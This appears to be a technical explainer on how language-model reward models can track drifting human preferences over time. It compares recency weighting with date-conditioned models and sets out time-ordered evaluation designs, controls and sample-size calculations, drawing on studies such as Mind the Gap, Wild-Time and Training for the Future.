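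*PEARL* (2026) is a method for learning users' changing preferences by trying out different options. In its simulation, preferences settle in the same way, changing during the first three of ten rounds and then staying fixed. The method didn't overtake a greedy baseline, which doesn't explore, until the fourth round, and it finished 3.6 points ahead. *PEARL* leaves out continuous drift, arguing that real preferences settle after a transition.

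A developer's data can end while preferences are still changing, even if they eventually settle. In Chen and colleagues' data, rejections were still rising when the record ended. Zheng found a change in reviewers' taste that took seven years, longer than most preference datasets cover.

The simulated changes are also unrealistically large. The labels came from different countries or scoring programs, not from people who changed their minds, and some versions reversed every label. By comparison, Chen and colleagues found no trend in how often voters chose the stronger model's answer in 2024. The experiments show that recency weighting helps if many labels reverse, but they don't estimate how often real labels do.

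Some labels are likely to become outdated because the facts have changed. In a summary for general readers, Son and colleagues give the example of asking how good language models are at mathematics, a question with different answers in 2020 and 2025. Raters who prefer the correct answer in both years will choose differently even though their taste hasn't changed. This is still preference drift for a reward model, but it is unlikely to follow a trend that carries over to other prompts.

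### Why the time step in the prompt may not have helped

Son and colleagues did not investigate why tDPO failed. The training data did contain enough information to do better, because NS-DPO learned more from the same comparisons. To match it, tDPO would have had to learn that labels from late steps follow different opinions from labels from early steps, and apply the late ones at step 101. There are several possible reasons why it did not, all of them hypotheses:

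- LoRA trained relatively few weights, perhaps too few to learn how the step should change the model's preferences across many unrelated survey questions. The size of the backbone is a less likely cause. Dhingra and colleagues found that a date helped a language model about a tenth as large, although they were testing facts and trained all of its weights.
- The step numbers meant nothing outside the dataset. A language model has read a great deal of text about 2020 and 2025, and could connect those years with changes it already knows about. It has no such knowledge of step 20 or step 87.
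- The test step, 101, never appeared in training. The only other three-digit step was 100, so the model had little evidence about how to treat such a number.
- The researchers describe a single way of adding the step to the prompt. Another wording or position might have worked better.

A developer could test some of these explanations without retraining the model. If accuracy rises when she scores the same test pairs at step 100, the unfamiliar number was at least part of the problem. If the scores at step 1 are also the same as at step 100, the model ignores the step. Retraining with real years, or with all the model's weights updated, would test two others.

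Language models can use a time written in the prompt when the answer depends heavily on it, as the answers did in Siavoshian and colleagues' tasks. So tDPO's failure, with one backbone and one training method, is weak evidence against date-conditioned reward models. It does show that a model won't necessarily use a date in its prompt.

### Choosing between the methods

A developer who only needs scores for the present should try recency weighting first. It adds one number to the training loss, and users don't have to give the model a scoring date. The date input is worth adding only if a date-conditioned model does better than recency weighting on recent comparisons.

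Recency weighting reduces the influence of all old comparisons, even those about preferences that have not changed. Suppose every comparison about tax advice is 50 steps old. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each counts only 8% as much as a new comparison about cooking, even if people still want the same things from tax advice. A date-conditioned model can give old comparisons full weight and learn from the data which preferences depend on the date. It can also score answers for any past period, which lets a developer see what has changed.

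Son and colleagues suggest that NS-DPO could also target a date other than the present, by giving less weight to comparisons made further from that date, whether before or after. For a target date $s$, the weight would be $\gamma^{|s-t_i|}$. Each target date would need its own training run. This weighting would not help with future dates, because moving $s$ one step further past the data multiplies every weight by the same $\gamma$. The relative weights do not change, so the best scores for 2027 and 2030 are identical. A date-conditioned model can give different scores for those two years, but the difference may have no basis in the training data.

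Recency weighting also makes trends harder to learn. With $\gamma = 0.1$ in the rice example, votes from 2023 have 1% of the weight of votes from 2025. A developer who added a date input to a model trained with those weights would have almost no evidence about the older part of the trend. More even weights across periods would be better for extrapolation.

Two other approaches don't use a date in the prompt. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes continual alignment. A developer trains the assistant on current preferences and adds a penalty for moving too far from earlier versions, and sometimes also uses a memory of older comparisons. The penalty helps preserve old preferences, which recency weighting makes easier to forget. The developer therefore has to set the penalty's strength so that the assistant keeps useful behaviour but not outdated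 tastes.

The second approach gives the reward model a few recent comparisons in its input, from which it infers what people now prefer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes this as an alternative to retraining whenever preferences change. It argues that choices alone do not contain enough information to recover the underlying scores, so it also uses the time people took to choose. This approach could follow changes that past trends would not have predicted, but it needs comparisons from the period in question, so it cannot score answers for a future date.

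*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also combines DPO with weights that depend on time, but its $t$ is the position of a turn within one conversation. The method is designed for cases where a user's latest message conflicts with an earlier one, so its results are not evidence about comparisons collected in different months or years.

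## Setting aside later periods as the test set

Son and colleagues could test their methods at step 101 because they had generated the preferences for that step themselves. A developer with real comparisons has to hold back the most recent ones, train on the earlier ones and check how well the model predicts those held back. Machine learning developers usually draw the test set at random from the whole dataset, but this cannot show whether a model will still predict preferences accurately in later periods.

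### What a random split misses

In the uneven version of the rice example, 800 votes come from 2023 and 100 from each of the next two years, and 64% of all the votes favour the long answer. A date-blind model trained on a random nine-tenths of these votes will predict that about 64% of people prefer the long answer. About 64% of the votes in the remaining tenth favour it, so the prediction looks correct, and the model picks the preferred answer 64% of the time. If only 28% of people prefer the long answer in 2026, the same model will pick the preferred answer 28% of the time that year. The random test could not detect this drop because its votes came from the same years as the training votes, in the same proportions.

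A date-conditioned model can pass the same test by period memorisation, so its score reveals nothing about its predictions for 2026.

*Aeolus* (2025), a dataset for predicting flight delays, shows the effect on real data. A standard neural network had an AUC of 0.645 with a random split and 0.600 when the test flights came after the training flights. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. In *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how content spreads, a random split raised every method's score on one dataset, often by a lot, but the size of the effect varied between datasets.

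A lower score on later data can mean that the model is out of date or that the later data are harder to predict. A single time-ordered split cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Two training sets of equal size

At DeepMind, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, dealt with this by training language models in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same test set, 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, with 1,000 for each month. Their training sets were equally large and differed only in their dates:

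- The time-stratified set contained every document up to September 2017. The last three months of 2017 served as validation data, which developers use to choose a model's settings.
- The control set started with the latest documents from 2019, leaving out the test documents, and went back in time until it was as large as the time-stratified set.

The models had 287 million parameters each. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a pair on each of three collections and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

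| Collection | Share of control data from 2018–19 | Control | Time-stratified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (CustomNews) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

To find out whether the time-stratified model got worse as its data aged, they calculated the gap for each test month $m$:

$$\text{gap}(m) = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{stratified}}(m) - \text{PPL}_{\text{control}}(m)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{control}}(m)}$$

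where PPL is perplexity. Raw perplexity would have been misleading, because some months have longer documents, which raise the perplexity of any model. The gap grew over the two years in all three collections.

Some months can also be harder for a reward model than others. Suppose its accuracy falls from 70% in January to 64% in June, while the accuracy of a control with recent data falls from 71% to 66%. Most of the fall then comes from harder comparisons, perhaps because the two answers in each comparison have become more alike. The lack of recent data lowers accuracy by only one point in January and two in June.

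Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a time-stratified model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than the smaller one. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but it fell behind at about the same rate. By late 2019, the small control model had overtaken it on both news collections. The pattern also held when they moved the test years back in five versions of the experiment, and when they trained models on 11 equally large datasets with progressively earlier end dates, going back to September 2012. In German, the gap was 15.2%.

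The average hid large differences. The time-stratified model fell behind fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. When questions about 2009 news were accompanied by the relevant article, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on data up to the end of 2009. Developers should therefore also calculate a reward model's gap separately for each kind of prompt, because a change in one kind may barely move the average.

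The size of a gap also depends on how much of the control set comes from the test period. Lazaridou and colleagues give this as the reason the gaps are larger for CustomNews and the abstracts. The 16.0% figure is therefore not evidence that language changed faster in CustomNews than in the other news collection.

### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended later-period testing beyond language modelling to six tasks with images, hospital records and short texts. The table shows the results of ordinary training, which ignores the date. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the hospital deaths task, which uses AUC times 100.

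| Task | Tested on the training years | Tested on later years | Tested on later years, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic from news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject from titles of preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

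The last column works like a control, although Yao and colleagues do not mention matching the sizes of the training sets. (For the portraits, their control comparison gives the later-years score as 82.0, not 79.5.) Adding data from the later years recovered most or all of the loss on five tasks but didn't help on readmission. The fall from 73.0 to 61.3 on readmission may therefore mean that later patients were harder to predict, not that the model was out of date.

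Their main protocol, Eval-Fix, uses one cut-off date and reports two scores. If $R_t$ is the score in test period $t$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of test periods, these are

$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} R_t$$

On the portraits, ordinary training averaged 79.5% but managed only 63.1% in the worst year. The second protocol, Eval-Stream, imitates a developer who updates a model regularly. It tests the model after each period $i$ on the next $K$ periods, and averages over all $n$ starting points:

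$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\,\min_{i<j\le i+K} R_{i,j}$$

where $R_{i,j}$ is the score in period $j$ of the model trained up to period $i$.

The drops are probably larger than those in a typical dataset, because Yao and colleagues looked for datasets with substantial drops and chose the cut-off date with the largest drop for each one. They left out a rainfall dataset on which training on all periods raised accuracy only from 46.1% to 47.6%. Someone testing whether preferences drifted at all should fix the cut-off before looking at any results.

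Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 other methods, and none consistently beat it. For example, averaging a network's weights during training gave the best accuracy on later portraits, 84.3%, but did worse than ordinary training on readmission. Training on one period after another raised accuracy on preprint subjects from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered the score for deaths in hospital from 72.9 to 63.4.

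None of the 13 methods took the date as an input. Some used it only to put the data in order. Three others treated overlapping windows of time as separate sources of data (ten years of data would give eight three-year windows) and trained the model to work equally well on all of them. The 13 methods' failure to beat ordinary training is therefore not evidence against date-conditioned models.

### What later studies add

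Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, reran two of the Wild-Time tasks and divided each model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the test period:

$$g(t, \tau) = \frac{A(t, \tau)}{A(\tau, \tau)}$$

$A(t, \tau)$ is the accuracy in period $\tau$ of a model trained in period $t$. One model trained on portraits from around 1970 was about 99% accurate on portraits from that period but only about 77% accurate on later ones. That was about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later years, so those models must have been only about 86% accurate. More than half of the 22-point fall therefore came from the later photographs being harder.

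This ratio overstates the model's performance when there are two options, because guessing is right half the time. The model's margin over 50% was only about three-quarters of the later models' margin. For reward models, the difference from the control in percentage points is a clearer measure.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, gave models the date and tested them on later periods. The tasks used tabular data to predict things such as delivery times and insurance sales. On average, three types of neural network did slightly worse when the timestamp was added as a single number (−0.05%) or as separate numbers for year, month, day and time (−0.39%). They did slightly better (+0.54%) with a learned encoding that combined yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles with an optional linear trend. Many of these tasks have strong weekly or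 yearly cycles, so this small gain may not come from the trend.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied judges, which are language models trained to choose the better of two answers. This is close to what a reward model does. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer to a question with a known solution. On mathematics problems, all the judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers. Retraining on answers from the newer models improved accuracy on the same test set by up to 7.6 percentage points.

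Changing preferences did not cause this, because a correct answer stays correct. A reward model tested on later comparisons can therefore score worse than its control even if preferences are stable, because newer assistants write different answers. To measure preference drift, the developer also needs later judgments of older answers.

### A layout for comparisons

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons a month from January 2023 to June 2026, and wants to know how well a date-conditioned model predicts preferences in the first half of 2026. She could divide the months like this:

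| Step | Training | Gap | Scored months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the settings | January 2023 to March 2025 | April to June 2025 | July to September 2025 |
| Final test | January 2023 to September 2025 | October to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |

The gap between the training and test periods represents the time a developer needs to clean the data, train the model and deploy it. It also keeps a single batch of annotations from being split between the training and test sets.

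After choosing the settings, she trains a new model on data that includes the validation months. Cai and Ye's results suggest this is worth doing. When they moved the training data closer to the test period and kept the validation and test sets the same, scores improved by 1.62% on average. Another 0.59% came from making the gap between the training and validation data about as long as the gap between the training and test data, which is why both rows of the table have a three-month gap.

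Cai and Ye also tried drawing the validation data at random from everything before the test period. This raised scores by 2.17% on average but made them much less stable from run to run. Training on the latest months and validating on the earliest gave almost the same gain with more stable results. Neither choice suits a date-conditioned reward model. Random validation data come from the same months as the training data, so a model can score well by memorising those months. Validating on the earliest months favours models that can extrapolate a trend backwards in time.

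For the control, the developer splits the comparisons from each test month in half. One half, 3,000 comparisons in all, becomes the test set. The other half goes into the control's training set, together with 30,000 comparisons from July 2023 to December 2025. The control's training set then has 33,000 comparisons, the same number as the time-stratified set.

Only 9% of the control's data come from the test months, so a date-blind control would hardly reflect them. Suppose the long answer to the rice question wins 50% of the earlier votes and 28% of the 2026 votes. The date-blind control then predicts 48%, so the two date-blind models differ by only two points even though preferences drifted by 22. A date-conditioned control can learn the 2026 figure separately. The developer should therefore train four models, a date-blind and a date-conditioned one on each training set. Comparing the two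 models trained on the time-stratified set shows how much the date improves predictions of later comparisons. The date-conditioned control shows how much better a model could do with some data from the test months.

All four models score the same comparisons, so the difference in accuracy between any two depends only on the comparisons where they disagree. If two models disagree on 10% of the comparisons, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for one month of 500 comparisons, and 0.6 points for all six months. A gain of one point would be hard to detect even in the full test set.

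Accuracy in the worst month is a poor measure when each month has only a few hundred comparisons. If a model's true accuracy is 65% in every month, its measured accuracy in a month of 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The lowest of six months will typically be nearly three points below the average by chance.

### Prompts and raters

Singh and colleagues also tested their judges on new answers to questions from the training set, and nearly all the judges did better on these than on questions they had not been trained on. Repeated prompts can distort the comparison between a time-stratified model and its control, because people often ask about the same events in the same month. The control's training set would then share many prompts with the test set, and its advantage could come from this overlap instead of from recent preferences. The developer can avoid this by grouping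 nearly identical prompts and keeping each group entirely inside or entirely outside the test set.

A model may also learn the habits of raters who judged thousands of pairs, particularly if they mostly worked on one kind of prompt. Testing on raters who appear in neither training set shows whether the predictions hold for other people. *From Leakage to Fidelity* includes a comparable "inductive user" split. New raters can also make taste appear to change, so a developer with enough data can report results for returning and new raters separately.

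It is useful to have raters judge the saved anchor pairs again in the test months, but the developer should leave some of those pairs out of training altogether. A model that predicts how verdicts on the omitted pairs shift must have learned something more general than each pair's past verdicts.

### Several cut-off dates

A result from one cut-off date may not hold for the next. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, predicted clicks on online advertisements with three types of model. With the first cut-off, a random split raised AUC by about 0.014 compared with testing on the nearest later day. With a cut-off one day later, the difference was almost zero. Part of the first difference may come from training set size, because the random split had 20% more training data than the first time-ordered split but only 1% more than the second.

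Liu also measured calibration error, the average distance between predicted probabilities and actual click rates. For the simplest model, logistic regression, this error was only about half as large under the random split as under the time-ordered split at both cut-offs, even though the difference in AUC had disappeared at the second. Reward models also need to be tested for both accuracy and calibration, since accuracy alone may not distinguish carry-forward from extrapolation.

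Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested models from every cut-off on every period, before and after the cut-off. On yearbook portraits, the most accurate networks were about 93% accurate within the training period and lost almost 14 points on later years. The simplest network lost only seven points, but it started at 69%, so it was far less accurate on later portraits. On Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating from the text, the models that fitted the training years best also got worse fastest and were among the least accurate on the most distant years. A developer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training months, or by how little its accuracy declines, may therefore not get the best one for later use.

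With the data in the example, the developer could use three cut-offs:

| Training ends | Gap | Test months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | October to December 2024 | January to June 2025 |
| March 2025 | April to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
| September 2025 | October to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |

She should train on the most recent 21 months before each cut-off, since the earliest cut-off has only 21 months of data before it. Otherwise the later models would have more data, which could alone explain an improvement. If the date helps at only one of the three cut-offs, it may have helped by chance, or because preferences happened to keep moving in the same direction after that cut-off.

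### Keeping the future out of training

The developer needs to choose settings separately for each cut-off, using only data from before it. If she tries 20 settings and keeps the one that does best in the test months, she has used those months' preferences to choose the model. This is especially harmful for a date-conditioned model if one of the settings is the penalty that links neighbouring periods, because that penalty affects the predictions for later dates that the test is meant to evaluate. Lazaridou and colleagues took the control's validation data from 2018 and 2019, which is harmless because a control is meant to include information from the test period.

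Preparing the data can also leak information from the test period into training. Liu built each model's list of categories from its training data alone, so that later traffic could not influence the list. A developer of reward models might remove careless raters by checking how often each one agreed with the others over the whole record. Verdicts from the test months would then affect which comparisons stay in the training set, so the check should use only verdicts from before the cut-off.

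The backbone's training data is harder to control. Suppose the comparisons end in September 2025 but the backbone's pretraining text runs to mid-2026. That text may include complaints about hedging and answers written by newer assistants. The reward model could then predict preferences in 2026 without learning any trend from the comparisons. The risk is greater if the backbone is a finished chat assistant, because its developer may already have trained it on recent comparisons.

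Holzinger and Colletti's third task may show this effect. Their models sorted scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into subjects, using text representations from RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019. Most models lost only about three points on later years. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the drop was small because RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary. Even a model trained only on papers up to 2005, for instance, used RoBERTa, which could have learned from text written ten years later.

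A control does not correct for a backbone that contains information about the test period. Both models in a pair have the same backbone, but that information helps the time-stratified model more, because the control already has some of it from its comparisons. This shrinks the gap between the models and makes preferences appear more stable than they are.

The safest remedy is to test only on comparisons collected after the backbone's release, since a model with fixed weights cannot have been trained on anything written later. The release date is also easier to establish than the exact end of the pretraining data. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the results of gene experiments, does something similar. Its main test set consists of experiments published after 2021, which were probably in language models' pretraining data, so it adds 19 experiments published after September 2025.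 Such a test set is small at first, though, and has to be replaced as developers adopt newer backbones.

For earlier cutoffs, the developer can use an older backbone. The yearly models of *DatedGPT*, each trained on no text from after its cutoff, would suit dates up to 2024. She can also estimate the leak by running the same test with two backbones, one released before the test months and one trained on text from those months. The newer backbone will probably score higher anyway, so she should compare each time-stratified model with a control built on the same backbone. If the gap between model and control is much smaller with the newer backbone, some of that backbone's apparent foresight probably comes from pretraining.

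## Telling extrapolation from memory of past periods

If a date-conditioned model predicts comparisons from a later period better than a date-blind one, it may have learned a trend, but it may also have memorized what people preferred in each training period.

The date-blind model is easy to beat because it averages all the periods together. A model that distinguishes the periods can score better on later preferences by reusing those of the most recent period, without predicting any change. Dhingra and colleagues' dated language model similarly improved on later years by keeping its answers about facts that had not changed.

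Conditioning on dates can also improve predictions about preferences that never change, because the model can keep one batch of carelessly labeled comparisons from distorting its predictions for other dates.

### An example with hedging

Suppose people compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one of them hedges. The score gap between the hedged answer and the direct one is then simply the weight on hedging, which falls by 0.4 a year:

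| Year | Weight on hedging | Share preferring the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2025 | 0 | 50% |
| 2026 | −0.4 | 40% |

Three models learn from equal numbers of comparisons from 2023 to 2025 and then predict choices made in 2026. The table gives their log loss, the average penalty that training reduces. The last column shows what the loss would be if the drift had stopped in 2025 and people were still evenly divided in 2026.

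| Model | Predicted share preferring the hedged answer | Accuracy in 2026 | Log loss, drift continues | Log loss, drift stops in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date-blind | 60% | 40.1% | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Carry-forward | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Extrapolating | 40% | 59.9% | 0.674 | 0.713 |

If the drift continues, the extrapolating model's loss is 0.077 lower than the date-blind model's. Carry-forward alone accounts for 0.057 of this reduction, about three-quarters. A developer who compares a date-conditioned model only with a date-blind one would therefore see most of the improvement even if the model had not learned a trend. If the drift stops, the extrapolating model does slightly worse than the date-blind one.

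Preferences can also keep moving, but more slowly. If the weight reaches −0.2 in 2026 instead of −0.4, extrapolation and carry-forward both have a loss of 0.693. Extrapolation is better only if the weight moves more than about half as far as the straight line predicts.

These two models differ in accuracy only because people happen to be evenly divided in the last training year. If the training data ran to 2026 and the weight in 2027 were −0.8, both models would be right 69% of the time, and only their losses would differ (0.637 for carry-forward and 0.619 for extrapolation).

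### Controls that separate the explanations

The next table lists six controls and the result to expect from each kind of model, assuming that some preferences keep changing after the training data end.

| Control | Model that averages over the past | Model that memorises periods and carries the last one forward | Model that extrapolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the later comparisons with their true date, then with the last training date | Same result | Same result | Better with the true date |
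| Retrain with the dates shuffled among the comparisons | No change | Drops to the date-blind level | Drops to the date-blind level |
| Withhold a middle period, then withhold the final one instead | Often good on the middle, poor on the final | Depends on the neighbouring periods for the middle, one period behind on the final | Good on both |
| Compare with a recency-weighted date-blind model | Worse | About equal | Better |
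| Split the results by whether the preference changed after training | Poor where it changed | No better than recency weighting in either group | Better where it changed, equal elsewhere |
| Simulate drift that continues past the training data | Loses to carry-forward | Equals carry-forward | Beats carry-forward |

Changing the scoring date is the easiest control because it needs no retraining. In the hedging example, the extrapolating model has a loss of 0.674 on the 2026 comparisons when the scoring date is 2026 and 0.693 when it is 2025. If the true date gives a worse result, either the trend has stopped or the model responds erratically to a date it has never seen. The developer can tell which from the score gaps. If the model is extrapolating, changing the scoring date from 2025 to 2026 should move the gaps in roughly the same direction as changing it from 2024 to 2025.

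Shuffling the dates during training tests whether they carry useful information. If a model trained with shuffled dates does just as well as one trained with the real dates, the improvement came from something else, such as extra parameters or a lucky training run. Shuffling can't distinguish extrapolation from memory, because it hurts a model that memorises periods as much as one that extrapolates.

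A more revealing version keeps each period's comparisons together and changes only the order of the earlier periods. Suppose the developer labels the 2023 comparisons as 2024 and the 2024 comparisons as 2023, so that the weights appear to be 0.4, 0.8 and 0. Carry-forward still predicts a weight of 0 for 2026, but the prediction from the best-fitting straight line changes from −0.4 to 0. Swapping the earlier periods therefore changes an extrapolating model's forecast but not a carry-forward model's.

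The third control, withholding a middle period, is easy to misread because a model that ignores dates can pass it. Suppose the developer trains on 2023 and 2025 and withholds 2024. A date-blind model predicts that 59.5% will prefer the hedged answer in 2024, close to the true share of 59.9%, because the middle of a steady trend lies near the average. With a longer record, the developer can avoid this problem by withholding a period nearer to one end. A model that does well on that period but badly on the final one can interpolate between dates but not extrapolate beyond them.

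Recency weighting is the natural baseline because it tracks recent preferences but cannot extrapolate beyond them. In the hedging example, no discount can bring its predicted share below 50%, so its loss in 2026 is at least 0.693. The developer should choose the discount on validation months, as carefully as she tunes the date-conditioned model. Otherwise the date-conditioned model may win only because she tuned it better.

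For the fifth control, she has to decide which preferences changed without using the votes she scores the models on. Suppose 20 people judge a pair in 2025 and another 20 in 2026, and opinion is evenly divided in both years. The measured share preferring the hedged answer will fall by at least 10 percentage points nearly a third of the time. If she puts those pairs in the "changed" group and scores the models on the same votes, a model that predicts a fall will look good by luck. She can avoid this by using half of the raters to sort the pairs and the other half to score the models.

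The drift in Son and colleagues' simulation ended before the test date, so the simulation couldn't test extrapolation. Testing it requires one version in which the drift continues past the training data and another in which it stops there. A model that wins in the first version and loses in the second is extrapolating, but that result isn't evidence that real preferences continue in a straight line.

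### How many comparisons this takes

In 2026, 59.9% of people choose the direct answer, as the extrapolating model predicts, whereas carry-forward is no better than a coin toss. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about 200 pairs:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.599 \times 0.401}}{0.599 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 200$$

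The test needs about 200 drift-sensitive pairs, meaning pairs whose two answers differ in a feature whose weight is changing. If only one comparison in 20 is drift-sensitive, that requires about 4,000 comparisons. A test set of 3,000 comparisons from six months would contain only about 150 drift-sensitive pairs.

This test shows whether opinion has moved towards the direct answer since 2025. Showing that extrapolation predicts the probabilities better than carry-forward is harder, because opinion must have moved more than about halfway to the forecast. The share choosing the direct answer must exceed 55%, where the two methods' losses are equal. Distinguishing 59.9% from 55% takes about 800 drift-sensitive pairs, or 16,000 ordinary comparisons.

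She should also identify the drift-sensitive pairs before looking at the results. Across all 4,000 comparisons, the extrapolating model is only half a percentage point more accurate, which is impossible to tell from chance if the two models also disagree on another 10% of comparisons for unrelated reasons.

Fixed pairs that differ only in hedging are all drift-sensitive, so 800 judgments are enough where 16,000 would otherwise be needed. However, these pairs test only the features the developer thought of.

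The training data need enough drift-sensitive pairs too, because extending a line amplifies any noise in it. With 200 hedging pairs a year, the estimated weight for each year has a standard error of about 0.15. If a straight line is fitted to three such estimates, its forecast for the fourth year has a standard error of about 0.22, roughly half of the 0.4 change it is meant to predict. A model that fails to extrapolate may therefore have had too little data to find the trend.

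### One later period is one continuation

Even a million comparisons from 2026 would measure only one thing about the trend, which is where it went next. Suppose the weight on hedging changes each year by the trend $b$ plus a shock $u$ that affects every comparison made that year. An estimate of the change from $n$ pairs has a variance of about

$$\mathrm{Var}(u) + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $s^2$ measures the noise in individual choices. (This treats the 2025 weight as known.) More pairs shrink the second term but have no effect on the first.

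Extrapolation can beat carry-forward in a single year by chance. Suppose the weight has no trend and moves up or down by 0.4 each year at random. After values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, it still has a 50% chance of reaching −0.4 in 2026. If it does, the developer could collect enough comparisons to establish beyond doubt that extrapolation did better that year, but the result would still be due to chance. Over both possible outcomes, extrapolation has an average loss of 0.713, against 0.693 for carry-forward.

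A tester needs to check the model's predictions for several changes. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of correctly predicting the direction of five independent changes. The changes could come from five features or from five cut-off dates. Changes in different features are not independent if they share a cause. For example, if a new group of raters dislikes hedging, length and bold text, predicting all three changes correctly is little more evidence than predicting one.

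Repeating the test at successive cut-off dates requires a long record of comparisons. Three years of training data before the first cut-off and five yearly tests after it would take eight years, far longer than Chatbot Arena or compar:IA has existed. Quarterly tests would be quicker, but one slow shift in preferences could produce the same direction of change in all five quarters.

### Using a date is not the same as extending a trend

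Researchers often check whether a model uses an input by removing or scrambling it. Siavoshian and colleagues did both with their separate channel for elapsed time. Scrambling the channel hurt performance more than removing it, because the model acted on the wrong time. When the wrong time implied a different answer that was among the options, the model chose that answer in 88–92% of cases, depending on the training run. When a timestamp in the text contradicted the channel, the model's answer matched the channel's time in 91% of cases.

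So the model clearly used the time, but none of these tests required it to go beyond the times it had learned. It was trained on intervals between 10 seconds and a week. A further test used unseen intervals from one minute to four days, all within that range. The model's accuracy was 83.8%, and a simple linear model given the same time features and a description of the task reached 82.2%, both of which are evidence of interpolation.

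A developer can scramble the dates of held-out comparisons from the training years in the same way. The effect will be much smaller for preferences than for Siavoshian and colleagues' tasks. Scoring the 2023 hedging pairs as if they came from 2025 raises the loss from 0.619 to 0.693, and most comparisons are not drift-sensitive.

Text embeddings provide more direct evidence of a failure to extrapolate. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the embeddings of a few early texts from those of a few late ones. This gives a direction from early to late that can be used to rank other texts.

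The method worked well within a range of dates. On US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, one model's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.79 and an older model's had 0.59, where 1 is the correct order and 0 is the average for a random order. The researchers also tried newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025, with one averaged embedding for each day. Days that fell between the early and late examples were in roughly the right order. But when the researchers used the direction to place days before or after the examples, the positions did not continue along the line.

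Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects changes in the subjects of the news, not an abstract sense of time. That would explain the failure, because the subjects that distinguish 2020 news from 2022 news may be of little use for dating news from 2025. A reward model built on such a backbone could likewise have a representation that separates 2023 from 2025 but doesn't extend to 2027. The comparison is loose, though, because news subjects replace one another, while hedging can appear in answers from any year. A changing weight on hedging should therefore be easier to extrapolate. The embedding models also received no dates as input, unlike a date-conditioned reward model.

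### Methods designed to extrapolate

Temporal domain generalisation is the study of models that learn from a series of past periods and must work in a later one without any data from it. Its methods have extrapolated successfully, mostly when the change was smooth and followed a simple rule.

*Training for the Future* (Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of period memorisation. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label from several yes-or-no features at times 0, 1 and 2, and then at time 3. One feature matched the label 60% of the time at time 0, and this rose by 10 percentage points at each step. Another matched it 60% of the time throughout. Each of the other features matched it 99% of the time at one time step and was useless at the rest.

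A neural network given the time as an input learned to rely on a different temporary feature at each time in the training data. It was 99% accurate on the training data but 49.5% accurate at time 3. Testing on a random split of the training data would not have revealed this problem, because the temporary features work equally well on held-out examples from the same time.

The researchers' remedy, gradient interpolation, raised accuracy at time 3 to 70.9%. It adds a second term to the training loss:

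$$\ell\big(y;\, F(x,t)\big) + \lambda \max_{|\delta| < \Delta} \ell\Big(y;\, F(x, t-\delta) + \delta\, \frac{\partial F(x, t-\delta)}{\partial t}\Big)$$

Here $F(x,t)$ is the model's output for input $x$ at time $t$, $y$ is the correct label, $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term extends the model's output at a nearby time in a straight line to $t$ and measures the loss of the result against the same label. Training uses the nearby time within a window $\Delta$ that gives the highest loss. The penalty is high for a model that jumps from one temporary feature to another and almost zero for one whose weights change at a steady rate.

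Even so, a model that relied only on the improving feature would have done much better than 70.9%, because that feature matched the label 90% of the time at time 3. A simpler penalty on any change over time gave only 47.4%, because a strong penalty also removed the useful trend.

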